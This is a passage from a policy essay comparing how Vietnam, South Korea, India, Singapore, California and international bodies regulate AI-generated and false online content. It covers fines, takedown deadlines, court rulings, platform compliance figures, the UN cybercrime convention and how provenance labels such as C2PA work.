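Alam (2026) reports in *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* that authorities post on Facebook about people they have fined, often giving their initials, home district and a photograph with the face obscured. Some posts tell users to be careful whom they follow. The publicised offences include sharing a ghost story and posting a meme about a government-mandated biofuel. In what may be the same ghost-story case, Tuoi Tre News reports that a woman admitted inventing details in 37 posts about supernatural experiences on a trip. The driver who had taken her denied forcing her out of his vehicle. If readers could identify him, he had a fair complaint, but it would justify a lawsuit rather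 than police action.

Alam also found people who changed what they posted. In March 2026, a pro-Palestinian account asked followers to save copies of its boycott material, which it planned to delete before the new Cybersecurity Law took effect, because the law bans calls for boycotts that harm businesses. Users of Threads, a Meta social network, began recommending "good companies" instead of naming bad ones. One page administrator told her that the law "makes people police themselves". None of this material involved AI, and none of it appears to have been false.

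A staff member of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, whom Alam identifies as Lana Z., argues that fining ordinary users is cheaper and easier to do on a large scale than prosecuting them, while still creating "a significant chilling effect". Kian Vesteinsson of Freedom House worries more that the short removal deadlines push platforms to delete too much. Lana Z. accepts that the law also addresses real problems such as online fraud. In the article, both object to the breadth of the surrounding rules, but not to the ban on AI impersonation. The 88 Project's report, which predates the AI Law, raises a different concern about AI, that provincial and city governments are using it with telecoms companies to monitor social media.

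In its newspaper, quoted by Alam, the ministry answers that the law doesn't restrict freedom of speech and that citizens may express their opinions and aspirations online. There is also evidence that many users aren't frightened. *The Fine of 7.5 Million Đồng* (Trường An, 2026) quotes jokes about the standard penalty, such as "Waiting for the invitation to pay 7.5 million." In July, images of cleared forest near the Hai Van Pass set off furious posts about Vingroup, the country's largest private company, and calls for a boycott. When posts began to disappear, one user wrote that for every 2,000 removed, "we'll post 4k". As of mid-August, there was no public news of any fine over the affair.

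The jokes are ambiguous evidence, since people may joke about a fine because they don't take it seriously or because they think of it whenever they type. Altman-Lupu and Swanton say that whether the restrictions have succeeded is outside the scope of their report.

### What research on repression has found

The best quantitative study is *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020). It examines 36 well-known Saudis whom the authorities had imprisoned between 2010 and 2017 over online dissent and whose Twitter accounts were still active. Pan and Siegel collected the prisoners' 408,511 tweets and about 32.5 million tweets by other users who had retweeted, mentioned or replied to them. They also collected recent tweets from about 30,000 of those users, and every tweet by 14 similar public figures who had not been imprisoned. They used Google searches for the prisoners'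 names to measure private interest. To test whether changes in volume were more than chance variation, they compared them with changes around 10,000 randomly chosen dates.

Imprisonment deterred the prisoners themselves, who tweeted less both a month and a year after release. On a scale from −1 (critical) to +1 (supportive), their average attitude to the regime rose from −0.7 in the month before arrest to +0.15 in the month after release, but turned negative again over the following year. Imprisonment does not seem to have deterred others. Comparable figures who had stayed free posted as much as before and were just as critical. The prisoners' followers became more critical of the monarchy, although that result was not consistently significant. Released prisoners' tweets drew an average of 60 retweets each in the year after release, up from 13 in the year before arrest.

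This seems to count against the fourth premise, but Pan and Siegel name conditions under which they would not expect the same result, and Vietnam and China meet them. All 36 prisoners were prominent, so their arrests may not have made ordinary Saudis feel more at risk. When a state punishes ordinary users, others may learn something new about their own risk. Pan and Siegel cite China's 2013 arrest of a school student, apparently the Gansu teenager whom police detained under the new rumour rules. The Saudi government also couldn't reliably delete tweets, whereas China's platforms carry out the government's removal requests, and Alam reports that Facebook, YouTube and TikTok comply with over 90% of Vietnam's.

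Pan and Siegel also draw on the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who argues in her 2018 book on Chinese censorship that fear is not its main tool. In her account, the authorities mostly make sensitive information slightly harder to find, or bury it under other content, and reserve open threats for journalists, activists and other influential people. Most users never notice the censorship, so they don't resent it. A fine over a python, by contrast, is visible, slightly ridiculous and aimed at an ordinary person. Roberts's work suggests that such penalties risk annoying people, while the Saudi study suggests that they might frighten people more than imprisoning someone famous would. No one seems to have measured which effect is larger.

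Some press reports, such as VietNamNet's on Decree 174, present the fines for organisations as if they applied to individuals. This could make people more afraid to post, because they judge the risk by the fine reported in the news.

The governments' best argument and the critics' fourth premise both assume that punishing one person makes others hold back. If it does, the fines discourage honest critics as well as hoaxers. If it doesn't, they suppress very little legitimate speech but also prevent very few hoaxes. The fines can deter hoaxers without deterring critics only if the rule is clear enough for people to tell which posts are forbidden.

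Vietnam's rules on speech are not very clear even to people whose job is to follow them. In April 2026 a state-approved publisher in Hanoi released a book explaining Ho Chi Minh's life to young readers in modern slang, and state newspapers, including the Party's *People's Daily*, covered it warmly. In June a retired official complained online that the language was disrespectful. By July, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), police had arrested five people for anti-state propaganda, including the author and three senior staff of the publishing house, and the culture ministry had fined 23 newspapers for promoting the book. More than a dozen journalists were warned, suspended or dismissed.

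## How similar laws work where courts can overturn them

Critics of the Vietnamese and Chinese penalties often say that a law's setting matters more than its wording, and that a ban on fake content is dangerous unless independent judges can strike it down. Democracies have also passed deepfake laws, so this claim can be tested. If it is right, similarly worded laws should have different results under different courts. Otherwise, the differences should come from what the laws forbid, whose interests they protect, or who makes the first decision.

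### California's election deepfake laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advert in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, denounced the video and on 17 September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

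One of the laws, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue the person who posted it. It covered realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, or to undermine confidence in the result. Judge John Mendez blocked it after 15 days and made the block permanent in August 2025.

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited robocalls, allegedly from President Biden, that urged New Hampshire voters not to vote. But American courts require a law that singles out political speech by its content to use the least restrictive means available, and he found that California's AB 2839 did not. Defamation and privacy law already helped people whose reputations suffered. A narrower law could have covered only false statements about when and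 where to vote, or let only the injured candidate sue. California had also not shown that fact-checking would fail.

Two of his other grounds also apply to Vietnam. AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt candidates but not those that flattered them, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. A fine for content that damages an agency's reputation has the same bias. He also found the law too vague, because whether a video harms a candidate depends on who watches it. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris parody was illegal, the lawyer took no position.

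AB 2839 allowed satire that carried a disclaimer, while Vietnam's Decree 330 has no similar defence for labelled content. Mendez thought the exception gave satire no protection, because the required text would have filled the screen in many videos and a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". A smaller label would fix the size problem but not the effect on the joke. A defence based on such a label would still be an improvement for Vietnamese storytellers.

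The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. In a separate judgment, Mendez (2025) barred the state from enforcing it against X and the video site Rumble. The ruling was based on a different ground, Section 230, a federal statute that stops courts from treating platforms as the publishers of their users' posts. It left some of the companies' other claims undecided.

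California appealed in September 2025. MediaPost's *California To Court* reports that the attorney general wants the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026 and the challengers answered in March. X's law firm, Cahill (2026), counts eleven briefs supporting the challengers. The court does not appear to have ruled. The briefs concern AB 2655, so the ruling on satire seems likely to stand for now.

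That ruling stops state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs, but not against anyone else. An offended viewer might still sue another satirist, who would have to persuade a new judge to follow Mendez's ruling.

In other states, too, the outcome has depended on the judge and on how quickly challengers acted. In September 2026 a federal judge found that Montana's law requiring disclaimers on negative AI campaign adverts probably violates the First Amendment. Her order also covers only the former legislator who sued and his political committee, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Minnesota goes further than California or Montana and makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person knows it is fake and means to hurt a candidate or influence the vote. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's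 Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law, although the same argument had won in California. In a separate case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), a federal appeal court left the law in force because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for an emergency block. Neither Minnesota ruling decided whether the law violates free speech.

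### South Korea's 90-day ban

On paper, South Korea's law is harsher than any American state's. Article 82-8 of its election law, which parliament amended in December 2023, forbids making, editing or posting realistic AI deepfakes for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won (roughly US$7,000 to 35,000), according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*. Labelling such content makes it legal before the 90 days begin, but not during them.

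In practice the National Election Commission mostly asks platforms to delete posts. According to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases*, the commission took 387 actions under the article in the 2024 general election: 384 deletion requests, two requests to comply and one warning. In the 2025 presidential election the total was 10,510, about 27 times as many. The rise is due partly to better AI tools and partly to the staff the commission had assigned to look for deepfakes.

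The 2026 local elections were following the same pattern. By 20 May the commission had asked for 8,832 deletions, issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). That is about one stronger measure for every 250 deletion requests. By 28 May the requests had passed 10,300, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. Digital Today reports that police had also caught 921 people for "black propaganda" by late May, but that category includes false claims of every kind, so the figure is weak evidence about deepfakes.

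Few South Koreans therefore risk prison over a deepfake, but thousands have had posts removed. One image that went viral in May showed a man resembling the party leader Cho Kuk carrying groceries through a market. The image seems harmless, but if someone made it for the campaign, the ban covers it just as it covers a forged confession. Platforms seem to comply readily. Of the 251,379 illegal online posts of all kinds that the commission found across four elections, about 10,000 were still up. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports a politician's complaint that this was too many.

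South Korea once had an offence much like Vietnam's, punishing false online communication intended to harm the "public interest". In January 2009 prosecutors used it against a blogger known as Minerva, who had written that the government had ordered banks to stop buying dollars. A court acquitted him that April, and in December 2010 the Constitutional Court struck the offence down because the term "public interest" was too vague. Article 82-8 is the sort of narrow rule a legislature writes after such a ruling, since it covers only realistic fakes in elections.

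### India's three-hour deadline

India's rules are the closest of the four to Vietnam's. The government amended them by ministerial notification on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026) explains that the changes extend platforms' existing duties on unlawful content to synthetic media. Platforms must permanently label synthetic media, and they now have three hours instead of 36 to remove whatever the authorities flag. Vietnam gives platforms 24 hours, or six in urgent cases. As DW notes, Indian officials can base a removal order on any of the country's laws, including those on public order.

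Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* adds that platforms must detect some unlawful synthetic content themselves. A moderator with three hours and hundreds of orders will rarely ask a lawyer whether a cartoon is illegal, and SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* raises the same worry. The government's reason for haste is reasonable, because a sexual deepfake can reach everyone the victim knows within an afternoon, and the old deadline of a day and a half was too long. That supports a short deadline for intimate images, but the new one covers every kind of unlawful post.

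Even before the new rules, Indian courts did not always protect satire. In February 2025 the government blocked the website of Vikatan, a Tamil magazine, after it published a cartoon of Prime Minister Narendra Modi in chains beside Donald Trump. The Madras High Court had the site restored in March, but only after the magazine took down the cartoon. That September the Patna High Court ordered the opposition Congress party to remove an AI-generated video in which Modi's late mother scolds him in a dream.

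Other rulings went against the state. Section 66A of the Information Technology Act carried up to three years in prison for "grossly offensive" messages and for falsehoods sent to annoy or insult. In 2012, police in Maharashtra used it to arrest two young women over a Facebook post that questioned the shutdown of Mumbai for a politician's funeral. The Supreme Court struck down the section in 2015, but some police forces kept charging people under it, and the court was still ordering them to stop in 2022.

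The comedian Kunal Kamra won a more recent case against a government fact-check unit. Under a 2023 rule, platforms risked losing their legal protection if they left up posts about government business that the unit had marked as fake, false or misleading. The government was therefore judging the truth of posts about itself, as under Vietnam's Decree 328. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed on whether the rule was constitutional, and a third found in September 2024 that it was not. A year later, though, the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the online portal through which officials send removal notices. The government can therefore no longer use the 2023 rule to declare posts about itself false, but it can still have them removed as unlawful.

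### Singapore's ministers and judges

Singapore holds regular elections that the same party has always won, and Freedom House rates it Partly Free. Its law of October 2024 bans online election content that uses AI or other digital tools to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something they didn't. The ban applies from the formal start of an election until polls close, a period of 18 days in 2025, compared with 90 days in South Korea. It also covers flattering fakes, so it avoids the bias that Mendez found in California's law. The Returning Officer, the public official who runs the election, can order a post's removal. Publishing banned content carries a fine of up to S$1,000, a year in prison, or both.

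That rule is narrow, but the older Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA) is broad and resembles Vietnam's rules. It lets any minister order the correction or removal of a false statement of fact when doing so is in the public interest. A statement counts as false if it is misleading "wholly or in part", which is close to the phrase "only partly true" in Vietnam's decree. The public interest includes preventing a fall in public confidence in the government.

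The usual order under POFMA is much milder than a Vietnamese fine because it leaves the post up and adds a notice linking to the government's version. Someone who disputes the order must first ask the minister to withdraw it and can then appeal to the High Court. The judge can cancel the order if the statement was true or an opinion, but does not examine whether the order was proportionate. The author normally has to obey the order while challenging it. In 2021 the Court of Appeal heard challenges from the news site The Online Citizen and an opposition party, and upheld most of the disputed orders.

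So judges in Singapore check whether the minister was right about the facts. That is a good deal more review than someone in Vietnam can expect after a commune police chief's decision, but much less than Kohls got, since no Singaporean court has ruled that the law itself goes too far.

### What differs

| Rule | Protected interest | Who acts first | What courts have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Candidates and elections | Any recipient or official, through a court | Blocked it for the plaintiffs |
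| South Korea, Article 82-8 | Elections | Election commission, through platforms | Struck down an older, wider offence in 2010 |
| India, 2026 rules | Whatever any law protects | Officials, through platforms | Struck down two related rules, upheld the removal portal |
| Singapore, POFMA | Public interest, including confidence in government | A minister | Review the facts of each order |
| Vietnam, Decree 330 | Security, order, reputation of agencies | Police | No judge has overturned a publicised AI fine |

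Vietnam, South Korea and India have all had broad laws against false or offensive online speech, and courts struck them down only in the two democracies. This comparison, unusually clear for law, supports the claim that a law's setting matters. But setting and wording aren't separate causes. South Korea's current rule is narrow partly because judges struck down a broad one, so comparing only the current wording would credit legislators for what the courts did.

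Courts protect people less against removals than against penalties. When someone faces a penalty, either the state has to go to a judge or the person has a strong reason to. Hardly anyone sues over a deleted joke. So where the state has platforms remove content, as in India and South Korea, an ordinary user's position looks more like a Vietnamese user's than the quality of the courts would suggest.

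### The festival horse in four countries

Suppose the man from Da Nang had posted his AI-edited picture of a festival gate, with the horse in a skirt and women's shoes, in each of these countries. Suppose also that a public body ran the festival and that the picture had no label.

In California the authorities would probably take no action against him. The state's election laws don't cover fabricated content about a horse, and disrespecting a public space is not an offence. The organisers, as a government body, could not sue for libel, because American courts have refused such claims since the 1920s.

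South Korea's ban would not apply either unless the picture was part of an election campaign. Defamation is a crime there, with up to seven years in prison for online falsehoods meant to defame, so a named designer of the gate could file a complaint and police would have to look into it. The festival's public owner could not file one, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that state bodies cannot be victims of defamation. The most likely result is a correction with a photograph of the real gate.

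In Singapore, a minister could declare the picture a false statement of fact that lowers confidence in the body that runs the festival. The minister's order would add a correction and leave the picture up. The offence from the crocodile case might also cover the horse picture, but without a search or public alarm, prosecutors would have little reason to bring charges.

He would have the most to fear in India. A horse in heels might pass as a joke, but if the gate were for a Hindu festival and the figure were a deity, someone would very likely complain that the picture insulted their religion. Police could open a criminal case, and an official could have the picture taken down within three hours. He could ask a High Court to quash the case and might well win, though perhaps after a night in custody and a year of hearings.

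The experiment produces something comparable to his real fine only in India, where the police would still need a judge to convict him.

### Are the democracies hypocrites?

A Vietnamese official could make a strong case that democracies are at least as harsh as his own country. Vietnam fines a man less than US$300 for a fake picture, while South Korea allows up to seven years in prison and India gives platforms an eighth of the time that Vietnam does to remove content. He could add that the democracies' laws protect politicians first, in ways that foreign critics would call censorship if Hanoi did the same. Newsom signed his bills after a video mocked his own party's candidate, and South Korea's commission has asked for the deletion of more than 10,000 posts in a single campaign.

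*The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019), by the free-speech researchers Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss, traced how Germany's 2017 law on deleting illegal posts became a model abroad. It found similar laws or proposals in at least 13 countries, including Vietnam, Russia, India and Singapore. *That Violates My Policies* (2025), from Mchangama's think tank, The Future of Free Speech, compared AI laws in six jurisdictions and raised concerns about lawful expression in democracies as well as China.

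Most of this is true, and it is a good argument against the Korean and Indian rules, but it doesn't justify fining the man with the horse. Even if a seven-year maximum for campaign deepfakes is excessive, that doesn't make a fine for an undressed gate ornament proportionate. A critic who applies the three-part test to both countries is not a hypocrite.

Governments in these democracies have lost court challenges to such laws. A judge blocked Governor Newsom's law after 15 days at the request of Kohls, whose video had annoyed Newsom. In India, a comedian won a case against the government over its power to decide what counts as false information about itself. Kohls's lawyers mock Newsom on their website, and the police have not summoned them.

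That reply doesn't cover the deleted posts, because no judge has seen the evidence about them. South Korea's commission could address this part of the criticism with little effort by telling each author why it asked for the deletion and publishing a random sample of the posts after the election. Outsiders could then count how many were serious forgeries, such as fake confessions, and how many were trivial, such as clips of politicians buying groceries.

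## Effects on international rules for AI content

Vietnamese officials already defend their rules by pointing to democratic ones. Alam reports that in 2026 the newspaper of the Ministry of Public Security likened the new Cybersecurity Law to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and to Australia's online safety regulator. Lana Z. of ARTICLE 19 told Alam that the comparison was "not fully accurate" because the laws differ in purpose, scope and safeguards. Such comparisons are easy to make because rules on AI content usually spread between countries, as legislators copy each other, a few platforms serve most of the world, and states negotiate treaties and technical standards together.

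### What Vietnam copied from the EU

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many concepts in Vietnam's AI Law as lifted from the EU's AI Act. The labelling duties in Article 11 clearly follow Article 50 of the EU act. Both laws require providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way and professional users to disclose deceptive content, and both exempt private use.

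Vietnam's version came into force before the European Union's. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers of systems that were on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act that summer but kept the August date. Vietnam gives existing systems longer, until March 2027 in most sectors and September 2027 in medicine, education and finance.

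The table compares the European Commission's *Article 50*, the official consolidated text, with the law passed by the National Assembly of Vietnam.

| Subject | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Vietnam's AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video |
| Visible label | Deepfakes, which by definition must falsely appear authentic | Any AI imitation of a real person or recreation of an actual event |
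| AI-written text | On matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility | Any text likely to confuse people about whether events or characters are real |
| Lighter label | Evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works | Cinematographic, artistic or creative works |
| Fake content that endangers security | No rule in this article | Banned by Article 7(2)(d) |

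Vietnam's list of works that may carry a lighter label omits the words "satirical" and "fictional". This may make little difference in court, since a satirist could still argue that a sketch is a creative work. But "satirical" would have been the most useful word for defending a sketch about an official.

The EU and Vietnam also have different rules for visible labels. The EU's definition of a deepfake includes fabricated places and events, but only if the result could pass as genuine. The Commission's guidance lets people consider what the intended audience expects. In Vietnam, a professional channel has to label a clip of a real minister riding a dragon even though nobody would believe it.

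The drafters of Vietnam's law seem to have started from the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, since both laws have similar bans on deceptive manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable groups. Vietnam's main addition is a ban on fake content that could seriously endanger national security, public order or social safety. Article 50 of the EU act penalizes failure to disclose the use of AI and doesn't make any content unlawful for being false. National market regulators, not police, do most of the enforcement, and their fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

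The Hanoi python video shows the difference. Neither labelling rule would have applied, because the man wasn't running a business. If he had been, a European regulator would have considered whether viewers could mistake the scene for real, and could at most have found that he failed to label it. The Hanoi police punished him for false information, an offence Vietnam did not take from the EU.

Europe has influenced Vietnam's rules, including through Germany's 2017 law on deleting illegal posts. Influence in the other direction is harder to find. China required labels on deep synthesis content in January 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act, but the European Commission had already proposed a disclosure duty for deepfakes in 2021.

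### How far platforms comply with Vietnam

Officials say that Facebook, YouTube and TikTok together carried out over 94% of the government's removal requests in the first half of 2026 (Chí Long, 2026, *Revoking 65 social media licenses, blocking 690 violating games*). For comparison, VietNamNet's *Vietnam pushes cross-border platforms to remove nearly 16,000 violations in 2024* covers a full earlier year.

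| Platform | Removed or blocked in 2024 | Removed or blocked, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Meta) | 8,981 items | 2,147 items and 63 accounts, pages and groups |
| YouTube (Google) | 6,043 items | 545 items and 18 channels holding nearly 13,000 videos |
| TikTok | 971 items | 275 items, 440 accounts and 10 audio files linked to about 115,000 videos |

The fall in the number of individual items is misleading, because removing one YouTube channel can remove hundreds of videos. TikTok now takes 3 to 12 hours to act, down from about 24. Fulcrum's *From Chubby Bear to Censored Content* recounts that TikTok joined the other two companies above 90% only after an investigation in which the authorities threatened to ban it.

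Meta reported restricting access in Vietnam to more than 5,300 items in the second half of 2025, mostly for allegedly distorting facts or insulting an organisation's reputation or an individual's honour. The total for the first half of 2024 was about 3,200, the fifth increase in a row, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024). Neither Meta nor Vietnamese officials report AI content separately, so these figures measure general compliance, not the treatment of synthetic media.

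A compliance rate also depends on what officials ask for and how they count. Meta's *Case studies* records that in August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles linked to overseas political groups and activists. Meta found that none of them broke its own rules. It temporarily restricted 23 in Vietnam, told the affected users, and did not restrict the other 77. This 23% rate on a plainly political request is far below the 94% rate for all requests, and it shows that a company can sometimes refuse despite threats to its service.

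The same month, the ministry told Meta to change the algorithms of Threads, its text-based network, to limit posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta removed specific topics from its trending list in Vietnam and said it did so to keep Threads available there. Users could still find the posts by searching. Counts of removed posts would not include a change like this, though it may have much the same effect as removal on posts that depend on strangers seeing them.

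### Why a rule can spread beyond one country

Companies usually apply a government's speech rules only within that country. According to Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*, the company restricts such content only where it is allegedly illegal. In January 2026, Facebook blocked a Vietnamese critic's profile in Vietnam. He wrote in Asia Times that readers there could no longer find him, while readers abroad were unaffected, and that he learned the reason only when followers sent him screenshots of Meta's published case study.

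That considerably limits the spread of Vietnam's rules, except when a post breaks the company's own rules, which apply worldwide. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube removes a video worldwide if it violates the site's guidelines. A government's complaint can therefore lead a company to remove a post everywhere. In August 2026 Saudi authorities reported 183 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages, which included political satire and news reports. Meta removed 92 for breaking its own standards and restricted the other 91 in Saudi Arabia only. Some of the 92 may well have deserved removal, but the Saudi government chose which accounts Meta reviewed.

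Companies have a financial reason to make their own rules stricter. The short removal deadlines in Vietnam and India leave platforms little time to get local legal advice. One broad rule on "misleading AI content", enforced by the same software everywhere, costs less than judging posts separately for each country and reduces the risk of a fine in any of them. No published figure shows how often companies do this, and they can cheaply geo-block political posts instead.

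Companies have a stronger incentive to apply labels worldwide than to apply removals worldwide. The EU's rules cover foreign providers if people in the EU use the output, and a company can't know where a file will end up, so it will probably mark every file. That is mostly harmless, but a stricter side effect is possible if platforms treat all AI content as suspect. Meta's country director for Vietnam said in April 2026 that the company's system shows AI content to fewer people even when it breaks no rule, according to Index.vn's *Meta Vietnam deploys a three-layer AI content control system*. If that is accurate and the system works the same way elsewhere, a satirist who labels a video as AI-made could lose viewers in countries whose governments never asked for such limits.

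### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. More than 60 states signed there, including China, Russia, Vietnam and several EU members. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

The convention contains no offence of spreading false information. China proposed one during the negotiations, covering falsehoods that could cause serious social disorder, but other states did not accept it. The offences closest to AI fabrication are narrower. Article 12 covers data forged with the intent that others rely on it for legal purposes, which would include a deepfake made to pass a bank's identity check. Article 13 covers fraud. Article 16 covers sharing intimate images without consent, but defines them as recordings of something that was private at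 the time. This definition fits sexual deepfakes poorly because they don't record real events, so states that want to protect victims will need broader laws of their own.

Critics worry about the convention's rules on evidence. Under Article 35, states cooperate in collecting and sharing electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. This covers several offences that the convention itself does not create.

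| Offence | Does it reach four years? |
|---|---|
| Vietnam, Penal Code, Article 117 (anti-state material) | Yes |
| China, Criminal Law, Article 291-1(2) | Only if the consequences are serious |
| Russia, Criminal Code, Article 207.3 | Yes |
| Türkiye, Penal Code, Article 217/A | Only if the offender hid their identity or acted for an organisation |
| Türkiye, Penal Code, Article 299 (insulting the president) | Yes |
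| Kazakhstan, Criminal Code, Article 274 | Only in its gravest forms |
| Pakistan, PECA, Section 26A | No |
| UAE, cybercrime law, Article 52 | Probably not |
| South Korea, election law, Article 82-8 | Yes |

Türkiye's threshold is awkward because anonymous authors are the people police would need foreign help to identify. Vietnam's administrative fines for false posts fall outside the convention's definition because they aren't penalties for crimes.

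Under Article 6 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, the treaty cannot be interpreted as permission to suppress freedom of expression. A state can also decline to help if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for political opinions. Germany could therefore refuse a Vietnamese request for data about Lê Trung Khoa, the exile whom a Hanoi court sentenced in his absence. But each state decides whether to refuse, so the protection is weakest between governments that both punish criticism.

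Vietnam's Decree 328 applies to foreigners involved in false information that harms Vietnam or its citizens, and it provides for mutual legal assistance against fake news.

### UN and Chinese proposals on AI

Other UN texts recommend labelling AI content but do not address offences. A General Assembly resolution of March 2024, drafted by the United States and co-sponsored by China, encourages watermarking and tools that show where content came from. The Global Digital Compact, which states adopted that September, calls on technology companies to identify AI-generated material and certify authentic content. Neither is binding. In August 2025 the General Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution creating it covers subjects such as safety, human rights and transparency, but has no rule on false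 or synthetic content.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes using AI to spread disinformation, manipulate public opinion, or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social order. It also calls for companies to obey the laws of each country they serve. The wording appears to cover a foreign campaign of faked election videos, which most democracies would also oppose. It could also cover an exile's satirical video of a leader, because it doesn't specify who decides when someone has disturbed social order. China's action plan of July 2025 also supports ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Alongside the plan, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

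Democracies have their own forum in the Council of Europe, a human-rights body separate from the EU. Its 2024 convention on AI binds states that ratify it, and states outside Europe can join. The convention requires transparency measures, including the identification of AI-generated content, within a framework that protects human rights. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) refers to it among other international texts.

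### How hidden labels work

A hidden label can help someone work out where a file came from, but it can't stop people from lying. China's national standard puts a short block of text in the file's metadata. One field shows whether the content is certainly, possibly or only suspected to be AI-made, and others hold company codes and reference numbers. Two spare fields can hold information that protects the label against tampering, but companies don't have to use them that way. Without such protection, someone with a metadata editor could delete the label or copy it into a genuine photograph.

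The main international alternative comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Software or a camera that uses its standard goes through several steps:

1. It writes a record of how the file was made, such as "created by an AI model" or "taken with this camera".
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image.
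3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key, and attaches a certificate that shows whose key it is.
4. When someone edits the file in compatible software, the software adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one.

A viewer's software can then check the signature and recalculate the hash. If the signature is invalid or the hash doesn't match, somebody has changed the file or the record. If both checks pass, the viewer knows who signed the record, though a dishonest signer can still write a false one. A missing record proves nothing, because taking a screenshot removes it. C2PA therefore also allows a watermark or a stored fingerprint of the image, which can help software find a lost record.

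| Feature | China's hidden label | C2PA record |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Compulsory for AI services in China | Voluntary |
| Files covered | AI-generated or AI-altered content | Any file, including genuine photographs |
| Protection against tampering | Optional | Signature required |
| What it records | AI status, company codes, reference numbers | Tool and edits, and optionally time, place and author |
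| Link to the author | Reference number leads to the service's records | Author's name not required |

Neither label has to contain the author's name. In China, police can still find the author because the reference number leads them to the service's logs and a verified account. A C2PA record could also lead to the author if the software company logged every file and the user who made it. The danger to anonymity therefore comes mostly from the rules on logs and identity checks. If a service kept no such log, its label would show that AI made a cartoon without helping anyone find the cartoonist.

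Vietnam is moving towards identifying authors by other means. Legal Initiatives for Vietnam (2024) warned that plans to make social networks verify users would expose their real identities to the authorities. The group found that companies nearly always removed content on request but met very few requests for user data. Decree 330's fines for slow replies to such requests may change that. Police already identify users without metadata. According to AP's *Vietnam's strict new social media regulations strangle free speech, report says* (2025), police in one province went through 13,328 members of a Facebook group, identified 20 local people and went to their homes to demand that they leave the group. A label linked directly to an account would make that search much shorter.

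Witnesses to police violence face a similar risk. The time and place that make a signed photograph credible can also expose the person who took it, and a certificate unique to one camera would link every picture taken with it. Witnesses need to be able to remove those details without invalidating the rest of the record, which C2PA allows for some fields. AI output can also be made detectable without identifying the user. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make their output detectable but doesn't require a number that leads to the user.

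### Whether democracies should agree common rules

Supporters of common rules argue that fraudsters who clone voices work across borders, so a law that applies only inside Vietnam does not help a victim in Hanoi whose fraudster is abroad. They add that labels are much more useful if every platform can read them, and Chinese companies make many of the apps involved. They also warn that if democracies do not take part, China and its allies will write the standards without them. Their best evidence for taking part is the cybercrime convention, where negotiators kept out China's proposed false-information offence and added an explicit protection for expression.

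Opponents answer that states can agree on the wording of a rule and still punish different conduct. "Harmful deepfake" may mean a faked bank call in one country and a cartoon of a minister in another. A common rule would let the second government describe its penalties as an international obligation, and foreign police might help collect the evidence. A treaty's protections would depend on governments that have already ignored similar ones. Police in Vietnam, for example, fined a man for disrespecting a lake, although the country has been bound by the Covenant's free-speech article since 1982.

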